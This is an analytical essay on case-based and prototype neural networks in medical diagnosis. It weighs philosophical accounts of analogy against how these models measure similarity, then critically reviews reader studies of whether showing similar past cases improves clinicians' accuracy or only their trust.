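Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy. The two cases must share observable features. In the past case, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Ruth's case meets the second condition, because her tumour produced the spikes by growing into the surrounding tissue. Helen's case may fail the third, because scarring from her operation could have produced a spiky outline without any tumour.

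A similarity score replaces the table with one number. A high score means that the positive analogy is large by the network's measure, but it doesn't identify the shared features. A difference lowers the score only if the network detects it, and the amount doesn't depend on whether the difference undermines the inference. The score omits the neutral analogy, which may be the most useful row for the radiologist because it shows that she needs Helen's earlier films.

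Adding more similarities does not necessarily make up for this, because some similarities provide no support for the conclusion, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a non-starter to say that support rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. In one of its examples, from Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" for swans behaves logically like "is congruent with" for line segments, since both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. But it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to cluster together because swans of the same colour do.

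ProtoPNet's similarity formula is a rule of this kind, because the similarity rises whenever the distance falls, whatever differences make up that distance. Its defenders can fairly reply that training has already given more weight to the features that predicted the biopsy results. Hesse's causal condition may also be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in a laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, but the correlation was strong enough to justify an experiment. A trained similarity score can also provide a correlation that a biopsy can test.

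But the lead letter also correlated with cancer. Even if the program could find a similar case without causal knowledge, the radiologist needs that knowledge to dismiss the letter.

The philosopher Paul Bartha has a more flexible test. Whoever makes the argument first explains how the shared features are connected to the conclusion in the past case, then looks for any difference that would break that connection in the new one. In Ruth's case, the connection is that the tumour caused the spikes, but scarring could have caused Helen's.

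### Two masses that look the same

Suppose the network registers no difference between Helen's film and Ruth's, so both have the same embedding. The distance between them is then zero, and any other case in the library is equally similar to both. Any score computed from the embedding alone is also the same for both women. A different metric or a better set of prototypes would not separate them, because the calculation would still start from identical numbers.

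Suppose the training data include 200 masses with this embedding. Of the 100 from women who had never had breast surgery, 90 were malignant. Of the 100 from women who had had surgery at the same spot, 20 were malignant. A network that fits these data well will give all 200 masses a score of 110/200, or 0.55. That is correct as an average, but far too low for women like Ruth and far too high for women like Helen.

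The model's image features can show only that the masses look alike. A radiologist who knows about the operation can add that Ruth's was cancer and that Helen's is less likely to be, because scarring can look like this. She would probably still recommend a biopsy, since a 20% chance of cancer is well above the 2% at which doctors usually recommend one. But she would look at the older films first, and she would give Helen a different idea of the odds.

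This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a radiologist who saw only the two films couldn't tell them apart either. Developers can add patients' histories to the input, but then the program also has to determine which parts matter. A breast operation matters and a knee operation probably doesn't, but an ordinary distance measure treats them the same way unless they are weighted differently.

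### Two masses that look different

The library might also include Nadia's case. She had a smooth, round, oil-filled cyst, also at the site of an operation. It was fat necrosis, which is harmless and can appear on a mammogram as a smooth cyst or a spiky mass. If Helen also has fat necrosis, Nadia's case is the more informative comparison, although their mammograms look quite different.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy explains why. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. "The mass is spiky" gives an attribute, and "the mass lies in the scar" gives a relation. An analogy carries over relations from one case to another but not most attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to do work, whether or not both are cylindrical.

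People also select among relations. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but not that it is hotter, because only the difference in mass helps explain why the planets orbit the sun. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems of relations "systematicity". The connections are higher-order relations, such as one event causing another.

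Nadia's case can be written as two such relations:

CAUSE [surgeon cut breast, fat was damaged]

CAUSE [fat was damaged, mass formed in scar]

Both may also hold for Helen, but Ruth's case has neither. Helen and Ruth share mostly attributes, which comes close to what Gentner calls a mere appearance match. Gentner and Markman (1997) write that such matches have little predictive use. That would be too harsh here, because a spiky outline does predict cancer. But it does so because of how tumours grow, which is again a relation.

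A network trained on films labelled "fat necrosis" could learn to put Nadia close to Helen, because training would pull the embeddings of smooth and spiky examples together. But Helen and Ruth have the same embedding, so any training that moved Nadia closer to Helen would move her just as close to Ruth, who had cancer. An image score therefore can't get both comparisons right. And if Nadia's film appeared beside Helen's, the radiologist would see a smooth cyst next to a spiky mass with no indication of what connected them.

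Adding more measurements doesn't always solve this. Kidney disease can raise blood pressure, and high blood pressure can damage the kidneys. Two patients could have identical blood pressure and kidney test results even though kidney disease caused the high blood pressure in one and resulted from it in the other. A program that compares their results one by one would find no difference.

Gentner and Markman argue that people judge ordinary similarity in much the same way as analogy, by matching things that play the same role. This makes it less convincing to say that ordinary similarity is enough for the model's comparison because Helen and Ruth are both patients with breast masses, while analogies link unlike things such as atoms and planets. In the analogy 1:3 :: 3:9, people match the first 3 with the 9, because each is three times the number before it, and ignore that the two 3s are identical.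 A distance between embeddings always compares numbers in the same position, and the program doesn't work out which parts of the two cases play the same role.

Gentner and Markman add that people, especially novices, notice overall similarity far more easily than a purely relational match. A program that retrieves look-alikes therefore helps with what people already find easy. It is still useful, because it can search more films than any radiologist has seen, but a radiologist is more likely to need help thinking of Nadia, the relational match, than of Ruth, the look-alike.

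Counting shared relations isn't enough either, because a doctor also has to know whether each shared feature counts for or against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about Mars to make this objection to systematicity. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Because present-day Mars is freezing, it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But freezing makes life harder, so the case for life is weaker for present-day Mars. Similarly, if a past patient developed a blood clot despite taking a blood thinner, a new patient who takes the same drug resembles her more than one who doesn't, but is less likely to have a clot.

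### Paradigm cases and network prototypes

Casuistry is a method in ethics for settling a doubtful case by comparing it with paradigm cases, which are clear cases that people agree on. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a US commission on the ethics of research, whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. A casuist starts from the clear case, says what makes it clear, and asks whether the circumstances of the doubtful case change the verdict.

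Courts reason from precedents in a similar way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. In 1932, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But another court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The courts therefore treated the lift case like the ginger beer case, even though a lift looks more like a crane.

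A paradigm case therefore needs an agreed verdict and a reason for it that people can apply to the next case. A network's stored cases become prototypes in a different way, although the word "prototype" can suggest that they meet both requirements.

| Term | What it is | How it gets its position |
|---|---|---|
| Mental prototype | A summary of a disease's typical features | The doctor's mind averages over many patients |
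| Exemplar | The memory of one patient | The doctor happened to see that patient |
| Paradigm case | A clear instance of a diagnosis | Clinicians agree on it and can explain why |
| Network prototype | Usually a piece of one past scan | Its embedding lay closest to a point that training had found useful |

A network prototype is closer to an exemplar than to a mental prototype. It could also be a paradigm case, but training does not guarantee this, because projection may tie the prototype to a patch from an unusual or doubtful case.

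Another weakness of IAIA-BL's prototypes as standards of comparison is that one radiologist labelled the margins of all the masses. Barnett and colleagues cite studies in which even experienced radiologists agreed poorly on such judgements. A prototype labelled "spiculated" therefore shows what one expert considered spiculated. It may be a clear example, but one radiologist's label can't establish that others would agree.

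The picture also leaves out most of the case. If Ruth's film supplied a prototype, the screen would show a few spikes from the edge of her mass but not her surgical history. The radiologist needs to know that Ruth had never had breast surgery to see that the comparison with Helen may fail.

### Choosing the cases and naming the likenesses

Developers could let experts choose the prototypes. A panel would select masses that every member considers clearly spiculated, record the reasons, and fix the embeddings of those masses as prototypes instead of letting training find them. Radiologists would then see real paradigm cases. However, the network would still measure similarity in its own way, so it might match a new mass to a perfect example of a spiculated margin because both films are equally bright. IAIA-BL's training penalty for matches outside the marked margin addresses this problem, so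 the two methods would work better together than alone. Fixing the prototypes might still reduce accuracy somewhat, because training could no longer put them where they separate the classes best.

IAIA-BL helps more because it names the likeness, labelling each prototype with a margin type from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary US radiologists use to report breast images. The label identifies which resemblance is supposed to matter, and the model's final layer shows how strongly each margin type counts towards malignancy. This partly satisfies Bartha's first step, although the layer contains a correlation and not an explanation of how tumours grow. It doesn't help with his second step, because the final layer receives only three margin scores. Without information about operations, it can't distinguish Helen from Ruth.

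Moghaddass and Rudin's model works on tables of patient data, which can include earlier treatments. For each similar past patient, or "neighbour", it estimates which features matter for the comparison with the new patient, rather than using one fixed measure of similarity. Moghaddass and Rudin argue that the program should compare patients with hip injuries on their hips, their age and related features, and patients with heart disease on features related to the heart. A new patient can have several neighbours, each matching a different part of the record. A doctor could therefore see that the model chose one past patient because of her circulation and another because of her hip.

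The neighbours then vote on the diagnosis. In the basic version,

support for a diagnosis = μ₀ + μ × (number of neighbours with that diagnosis)

where μ₀ is a starting value that every diagnosis gets and μ is the strength of each vote. If μ₀ is 1, μ is 2, and two of three neighbours had cancer, the support is 5 for cancer and 3 for a benign mass. The expected probability of cancer is then 5/8, or 0.63.

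This comes closer to an argument by analogy than a distance between embeddings does, because it shows which relevant features each past patient shares with the new one. But the formula counts every neighbour's vote equally, regardless of which features matched. In a prediction about the new patient's heart, someone who matches her hip injury counts as much as someone who matches her heart condition. Moghaddass and Rudin note that developers can replace the vote with another method, such as logistic regression.

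Differences between patients are also a problem, because the model can treat a feature as unimportant for a particular pair. It could match Helen with Ruth on outline and density and ignore the operation, and Ruth's case would then count fully toward a diagnosis of cancer. A casuist would have to explain why the operation makes no difference, whereas the model's match only has to fit the statistical patterns in its data.

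### Grote's defence of case-based models

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends case-based models without claiming that they reproduce a doctor's thinking. He argues that opacity makes it harder to find out whether a model will work outside its training data, and harder for clinicians and models to make good decisions together. For joint decisions, he argues, heat maps have a basic defect because they show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". If a radiologist can't tell whether a mass's margin is spiky or merely fuzzy, colouring it red doesn't help her, but a past example of a spiky margin might.

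This is why he considers case-based models better aligned than heat maps with the norms of clinical reasoning. Under these norms, colleagues expect doctors to be able to justify a diagnosis by pointing to recognised signs, even if doctors often diagnose without noticing what reminded them. A labelled example of a sign fits that practice.

Grote uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of exemplification to explain what the example contributes. Something exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. A tailor's fabric sample exemplifies its colour and weave. It also has a size and a shape, but customers know that it doesn't stand for those. Grote suggests that IAIA-BL similarly learns exemplifications of a disease's features, which help the clinician understand the diagnosis.

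Exemplification also depends on a convention about which properties a sample stands for, and a picture alone doesn't supply one. A tailor's customers know which properties of a swatch matter, but radiologists looking at an unlabelled patch of Ruth's film have no convention telling them whether it exemplifies the spiky edge, density, brightness or grain. IAIA-BL's margin labels supply one, so Grote's description suits IAIA-BL better than it suits an unlabelled ProtoPNet or a display of nearest cases. But a label can only establish what the patch is meant to exemplify. Experiments on the model are needed to determine whether the similarity score responds to the same property.

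Grote says that nobody has yet shown that the approach reduces diagnostic errors or gives developers better control over their models. He also finds it unclear how IAIA-BL's performance compares with that of unconstrained networks. Barnett and colleagues compared the two, but with too few masses to settle the question.

His most interesting doubt concerns fields where medical knowledge is less advanced. Radiologists broadly know what makes a breast mass suspicious, but there may be no settled list of signs for a stored case to exemplify when the task is to predict how a disease will progress, often from several kinds of data. This seems to conflict with Porter, Bareiss and Holte's argument for PROTOS, that stored examples are most useful where general theory is weak.

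Both can be right, because a past case can be useful evidence even if nobody can explain why it is relevant. Jonsen and Toulmin's commissioners also managed without agreed principles, but they could still argue about which circumstances mattered. Where doctors can't do that, they can't check the model's comparison either, so the fourth step of the argument fails in the fields where doctors would most want an explanation.

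### Whether likeness to clinical reasoning justifies trust

Reliabilists reject the whole approach and hold that a model deserves trust if it reliably gives correct results, whether or not anyone understands how. Grote discusses two versions of this view. Alex John London (2019) points out that medicine often knows that a treatment works without knowing why. He argues that causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading, because medical knowledge is incomplete and the models learn associations instead of causes. He thinks hospitals should judge models as they judge other medical interventions, preferably by randomised trials. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) base trust on validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

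On either version, a model's resemblance to clinical reasoning is no reason to trust it. A black-box network that had passed a good trial would deserve more trust than a prototype network that hadn't, no matter how natural the prototype network's explanations seemed.

Grote replies to London that trial results transfer less well for models than for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another, but a model can fail in a nearby one if the patients or the cameras are different. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. He also objects that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model, and that good average performance doesn't show that the model is right about a particular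 patient. He finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions sensible but too vague. They define a reliable model as one more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a slightly improved version of a bad model would qualify.

The point about transfer is a good reason to test a model in each hospital, which reliabilists would accept. It isn't a reason to prefer prototypes, because a case-based model can also fail under poor lighting. Barnett and colleagues hope that radiologist-like reasoning will carry over better to new patients, which is plausible, but only a test on those patients could confirm it.

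The point about particular patients is stronger. Suppose a trial shows that a model is right about 90% of spiky masses. The radiologist still has to decide whether Helen is likely to be among the other 10%, which she can't learn from the trial result. She needs to find something about Helen that makes the usual inference doubtful. If the display showed Ruth's whole mass, history and biopsy result, the radiologist would have a chance to notice that Ruth never had an operation. The radiologist would then be making the analogy herself, and the model would only have supplied the case.

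## What similar cases do for clinicians' accuracy and trust

A displayed case can give a clinician a reason to doubt a prediction, as Ruth's record might for Helen's diagnosis. Researchers test whether clinicians act on such reasons through reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without a computer's help. In two reader studies of similar-case displays, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. But the readers in both could also see the model's answer or work it out from the labels on the displayed cases, so the cases themselves may account for little of the improvement.

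### What a reader study has to separate

Systems that show similar cases usually show a prediction too. Clinicians who see both may become more accurate because the model is often right and they adopt its answer. They may also learn something about the patient from the cases that they couldn't learn from the prediction, or use the cases to decide when to believe the model.

The cleanest design has clinicians diagnose unaided, with the prediction alone, with the similar cases alone, and with both. Comparing the results for both with those for the prediction alone then shows what the cases add. The study also has to include enough wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. Otherwise it can miss over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

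Suppose radiologists use a model to help judge whether masses are benign or malignant. When they see only the model's predictions, they accept 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. When they also see similar cases, they find every prediction more convincing and accept 100% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
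| Correct diagnoses if the model is right about 80 masses | 80 | 84 |
| Correct diagnoses if the model is right about 60 masses | 70 | 68 |

With the better model, showing similar cases raises the radiologists' accuracy by four points, to 84%, even though they catch only 4 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8. If the model does worse at another hospital and the radiologists respond to it in the same way, the cases lower accuracy by two points. A study that reported only the 84% would make the cases look like a success.

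### Eight readers and 100 EEG recordings

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues tested whether ProtoPMed-EEG, their prototype network for intensive-care EEGs, helps non-specialists classify EEG patterns. They invited 13 people, of whom eight completed both stages and two completed only the first. The eight included a nurse, an EEG technician, and doctors in or after specialist training in fields such as neurology, stroke and dermatology. None was an EEG expert, meaning a doctor who had completed a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology. All received basic training material on the patterns.

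Each reader classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The researchers randomly assigned who got the help first, and the recordings came in a different order each time. The six classes were equally common, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The researchers chose recordings on which the experts agreed strongly.

When readers had help, the screen showed the new recording, one similar prototype with the name of its pattern, and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and every reader improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Readers recognised 65% of seizures with help, up from 45%, and agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62%.

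The crossover design lets each reader serve as their own comparison, and the individual results in Barnett and colleagues' preprint allow a check for practice effects. The five readers who worked unaided first gained 27 points on average, and the three who had help first gained 20. This gap could be due to practice, which would improve results in whichever stage came second, or to chance, since one group had only three people. Averaging the two groups cancels the practice benefit and still leaves a gain of about 23 points, so practice is not the main explanation for the gain.

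The display as a whole therefore probably helped non-experts classify clear recordings. The study can't show how much the prototype contributed, because no group saw the bar chart alone. A reader who ignored the prototype and always copied the tallest bar would have matched the network's score on those recordings. The rise in agreement between readers isn't evidence that the prototype helped either, since people who copy the same suggestion will agree more.

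The study's recordings were also clear examples of patterns that experts often disagree about. The network was probably right more often on them than it would be on ordinary recordings, so the readers had fewer of its mistakes to catch.

Readers also took longer with the help, averaging 32 seconds per recording compared with 25. They may have spent the extra time comparing the two recordings or reading the bar chart they were also shown. The difference is uncertain because the preprint gives the times as 32 ± 3 and 25 ± 39 seconds, while the journal prints them as ranges, 32–33 and 25–39.

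In a survey afterwards, one reader wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities". Another said the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", and a third wanted more varied prototypes. In these few remarks, readers criticised the similar cases that distinguish this network and praised only the probabilities, which any black-box network could provide.

In Duke University's press release, *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, Kingery (2024) writes that the model almost doubled accuracy, although 71% is about one and a half times 47%. He adds that the readers did better than people who had used a similar black-box algorithm in a previous study. Different readers or easier recordings could produce that difference between two separate studies. A sound comparison would need the same readers to use both algorithms on the same recordings.

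### Similar images and probabilities in skin cancer

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, came closer to testing cases on their own. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. These readers sorted dermoscopic images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. They answered unaided, then saw one of four kinds of help and answered again:

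- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- its probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar past images with known diagnoses, which the same network had found;
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). Neither the similar images nor the single probability of malignancy improved accuracy. The null result for similar images is somewhat credible because the readers gave 13,428 answers, more than 3,000 of which followed a display of similar images if the four kinds of help were evenly spread.

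The readers also spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities. They could enlarge the small images but seldom did, and did so less as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that similar images take more mental effort because the reader has to work out a diagnosis from the resemblances.

A likely explanation for the difference is that the probabilities revealed more of the network's answer than the images did. A weaker model can't explain it, because the same network produced the probabilities and chose the images. The image display always contained the four closest images for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in total, so the number of images didn't show which diagnosis the network rated most likely. Readers had to judge for themselves which group looked most like the new lesion, whereas with the probabilities they only had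 to find the largest number. With the probabilities, the average reader became about as accurate as the network alone, which was right 77.7% of the time, averaged over the seven diagnoses.

In a smaller study, similar images seemed to help a great deal. Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, recruited one experienced dermatologist and eight residents at a Zurich hospital. Each diagnosed 100 images unaided. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar images from a library beside each one. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%.

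| | Tschandl and colleagues | Gassner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 302 | 9 |
| Similar images on the screen | The four closest for each of seven diagnoses | The six closest, whatever their diagnosis |
| What counting the labels gives | Nothing | The right diagnosis 89.2% of the time |
| Accuracy with similar images | No improvement | Up from 62.2% to 84.9% |

A coloured border around each of Gassner's six images showed its diagnosis. Together, the images work as a nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 6, and readers can get its answer by finding the most common colour. That answer was right 89.2% of the time. Seven of the nine readers scored lower than this when they combined the display with their own judgement. The other two, who had also been the most accurate unaided, scored three or four percentage points higher, so they may have learned something from the images themselves.

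The two results therefore don't conflict. Accuracy rose towards the network's only when the display revealed the network's answer. The studies differ in other ways, including the network, the number of pictures and the screens. Tschandl's platform was designed mainly for phones and tablets, where 28 small pictures are hard to compare, whereas Gassner's readers worked on high-quality screens. Tschandl and colleagues note that another way of presenting similar images might still help.

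Gassner's design probably exaggerates the gain. The unaided round always came first, so practice and memory could only favour the second round. The mix of images matters even more, because Gassner and colleagues report that almost 80% of the test images were ordinary moles. A reader who answered "mole" every time would have beaten seven of the nine unaided readers. In the second round, rows of images bordered in the colour for moles would have made it obvious how common moles were, and a reader could have used that information without comparing any two lesions.

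Readers wrongly called 81 lesions melanoma, the most dangerous of the seven diagnoses, down from 171, and moles accounted for most of the drop. They also missed fewer real melanomas, 14 out of 64 instead of 21. That improvement is smaller but more convincing, because calling more lesions moles would have made them miss more melanomas.

Neither skin study had a group that saw similar images together with explicit probabilities, so neither shows whether adding images from similar past patients would improve doctors' diagnoses at a hospital that already displays probabilities.

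### What happens when the model is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues also tested how readers respond to a faulty model. For some images, they altered the probabilities so that the network appeared to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Compared with their unaided answers, the 155 readers in this experiment had a median gain of 9.5 points with the unaltered probabilities and a median loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones. Readers at every level of experience, including experts, did worse with the altered probabilities.

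In the main experiment, the least experienced readers tended to accept a prediction that contradicted their first diagnosis, even when they had felt confident in that diagnosis. This matters for ProtoPMed-EEG, which Barnett and colleagues suggest nurses and non-neurologists could use as an interim consultant when no neurologist is available. These users have the most to gain from such a system but are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

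Barnett and colleagues write that their explanations help users judge how far to trust a particular prediction. Similar cases might do this. If a network classifies a harmless lesion as a melanoma and shows three melanomas that look nothing like it, a dermatologist has a reason to doubt the prediction. But the cases usually come from the same embedding as the prediction. If a lead letter in the corner of the image causes the network to embed a benign mass near cancers, the score will be high and the nearest cases will be cancers too. The radiologist may take these cases as independent support for the score, although both result from the same mistake. Doctors can make this kind of error without a computer, as did the residents who misread an ECG after seeing one from a similar patient.

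The faulty-model experiment showed readers only probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether similar cases would have protected them or misled them further. Tschandl and colleagues leave open whether explanations would reduce the harm.

Gassner's study gives some direct evidence on whether similar cases can mislead readers, because most of the six retrieved images sometimes showed the wrong diagnosis. Over the 900 diagnoses, readers corrected 224 of their earlier mistakes and changed 20 correct answers to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20, the new answer matched the majority of the retrieved images. Gassner and colleagues take the small number as an important indication that the display does not produce overconfident errors.

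Comparing 12 with 900 understates how often readers made this mistake when they had the opportunity. They could lose a correct answer to the majority only on the 97 or so images where the majority was wrong, and only if they had been right before. Twelve lost answers would be a fifth of their correct answers if they had been right about 60 of those images, and half if they had been right about 24. The published totals don't distinguish between these possibilities, which imply quite different levels of safety for the display.

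The results for readers' confidence are more encouraging. On a five-point scale, their average confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct answers, but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones. A display that made every answer more convincing would have raised both by similar amounts. Individual readers varied widely, though. One resident's confidence in wrong answers rose from 2.26 to 3.33, while another's fell slightly.

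Showing a case with the opposite diagnosis might make mistakes easier to catch. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, describes a 2006 study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh that included decisions on whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection of young children. The study also tested showing participants the most similar case with the opposite outcome. They found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong, but it made little difference overall. This is roughly what one would expect of a good safeguard, which is only needed when something has gone wrong, but it may also mean that the counterexample appeals to people who already have doubts and does little to raise doubts in others.

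Gates and colleagues also report that Kenny, Keane and others tested similar-case explanations of black-box systems on 184 people. The explanations mainly affected how participants understood the systems' misclassifications. Understanding why a model made a mistake is useful to a developer who already knows the right answer, but a clinician has to recognise the mistake before anyone knows the right answer.

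### Approval compared with accuracy

People mostly like similar cases. After the EEG study, all seven readers who answered the survey believed they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with AI, while only three thought they had improved after the unaided stage. All seven would recommend the system to people learning to read EEGs. Nobody had told them their scores, so these answers reflect how the work felt. The readers' measured accuracy rose while they had the help, but that doesn't show they learned something they could use without it.

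Early work on case-based systems mostly measured approval. Gates and colleagues recount that in 2003 Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey asked people how convincing they found predictions about whether a drinker was over the legal alcohol limit. Predictions were clearly more convincing with a similar past case than with a rule. In the 2006 study, participants also found cases useful for bronchiolitis. They preferred a case closer to the boundary between admitting and discharging a patient, but had no such preference for boundary cases when the prediction was about blood alcohol. Each recommendation also came with a confidence value and a text listing the points for and against it, so the ratings may reflect those as much as the case.

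In 2019, Lamy and others tested a breast cancer display that showed how past patients resembled the new one. Gates and colleagues describe the 11 participants' response as very positive. Gassner and colleagues report that users in an earlier pilot study of image retrieval in dermatology found it easy and engaging but did not yet trust it enough for routine use. Neither summary reports a gain in diagnostic accuracy.

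*Cases are King* also reports an experiment that shows how far approval and accuracy can diverge. The participants were not clinicians; most were young and well educated, and 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each of the 89 people who completed it saw 12 predictions of whether a drinker was over the limit, each explained by a similar past case. They rated whether the explanation was informative and convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

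About half of the system's predictions were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Their average ratings, including those for trust in future decisions, were above the midpoint of the five-point scale for every version of the display.

Whether a prediction was wrong significantly affected all three of the participants' ratings. Gates and colleagues think the data suggest that wrong predictions got lower scores, though they say they can't be certain. Any drop was too small to make participants distrust the system overall.

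The least popular display showed two cases, the most similar drinker over the limit and the most similar one under it. It scored lower than the other versions on all three ratings once the analysis allowed for errors and for how similar the cases were. Gates and colleagues treat this as a disadvantage, which makes sense if the aim is a convincing explanation. But when half the predictions are wrong, people may be better off with a display that convinces them less. Participants didn't make their own predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the two cases would have helped them decide better. Tschandl's readers also lost interest in a display that gave every diagnosis equal space. People may dislike a balanced display because it leaves them more to work out, even if it protects them from some errors.

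ProtoSSL, the network that learns its ECG prototypes without diagnoses, is a medical example of approval and accuracy moving in different directions. Song and colleagues (2026) showed seven final-year medical students 20 ECGs covering four diagnoses. The students rated whether each prototype was a good example of its diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the new ECG. They did not know which of two networks had produced each prototype.

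| | ProtoSSL | Network trained directly on the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype rated a good example | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Match rated convincing | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| AUROC on the same ECG collection | 0.881 | 0.900 |

The students preferred the slightly less accurate network. With seven raters, the reported p-value of 0.0156 is possible only if all seven favored the same network, and they did so on both questions. Song and colleagues conclude that better classification doesn't necessarily produce prototypes that people prefer. A hospital might reasonably accept the lower AUROC if clear examples helped its doctors.

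But the students didn't diagnose anything, and Song and colleagues used only ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. This makes the comparison of the explanations fairer, since a wrong prediction could have spoiled the match, but they didn't test the effect of a convincing match when the diagnosis is wrong. If a network always finds persuasive examples, its mistakes could be harder to reject.

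Clinicians' trust in an algorithm is more useful when they can test the algorithm. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (Cai et al., 2019) describes tools that let pathologists searching for images specify which kind of similarity mattered to them at that moment. In two evaluations, the tools made the retrieved images more useful for diagnosis and increased trust in the algorithm, without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The pathologists also preferred them to a traditional search interface.

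This study compares two ways of searching for similar cases, so it doesn't measure what the cases add to a diagnosis. Trust was higher, but the study reported no gain in accuracy. The pathologists also used the tools to test how the algorithm worked and to tell its errors from their own. A pathologist who changes the search and sees the results change in a strange way learns something about the algorithm's limits that she couldn't learn from a fixed row of pictures. Finding out whether this also leads pathologists to accept fewer mistakes would require a study that plants errors and counts how many they catch.

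### From reader studies to routine care

Gassner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that dermatologists had not adopted current image-retrieval methods in routine consultations, partly because a lack of interpretability limits trust. Their own system used saliency maps, a kind of heat map, to improve the search. The readers never saw these maps, so the gain in the study can't have come from them better understanding how the search worked.

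Tschandl and colleagues came closest to ordinary practice in a further experiment with 11 doctors who had examined patients with suspicious lesions in person. The doctors later saw the same patients' images and basic details, along with the network's probabilities, but were not told that they had treated these patients. For benign lesions, they changed 7 of 45 decisions from removal to monitoring, and the number of malignant lesions left unremoved did not increase. These later decisions did not affect the patients, and the doctors saw no similar cases. The same method could test the effect of similar cases by showing half the doctors the probabilities alone and the other half the probabilities and similar past patients.

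Displays would also mislead clinicians at a different rate in routine use. Each diagnosis was equally common in the EEG study and Tschandl's main experiment. In a clinic where most lesions are harmless, a larger share of a model's cancer predictions will be false alarms, so clinicians' ability to reject them matters more. A trial in routine care would have to follow patients long enough to count both unnecessary operations and missed cancers.

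It would also need to show more of each past case. Readers in the EEG and skin studies saw past recordings or images with their diagnoses, but not the past patients' histories. Gassner's readers also had no history for the new patient, which Gassner and colleagues list as a limitation.
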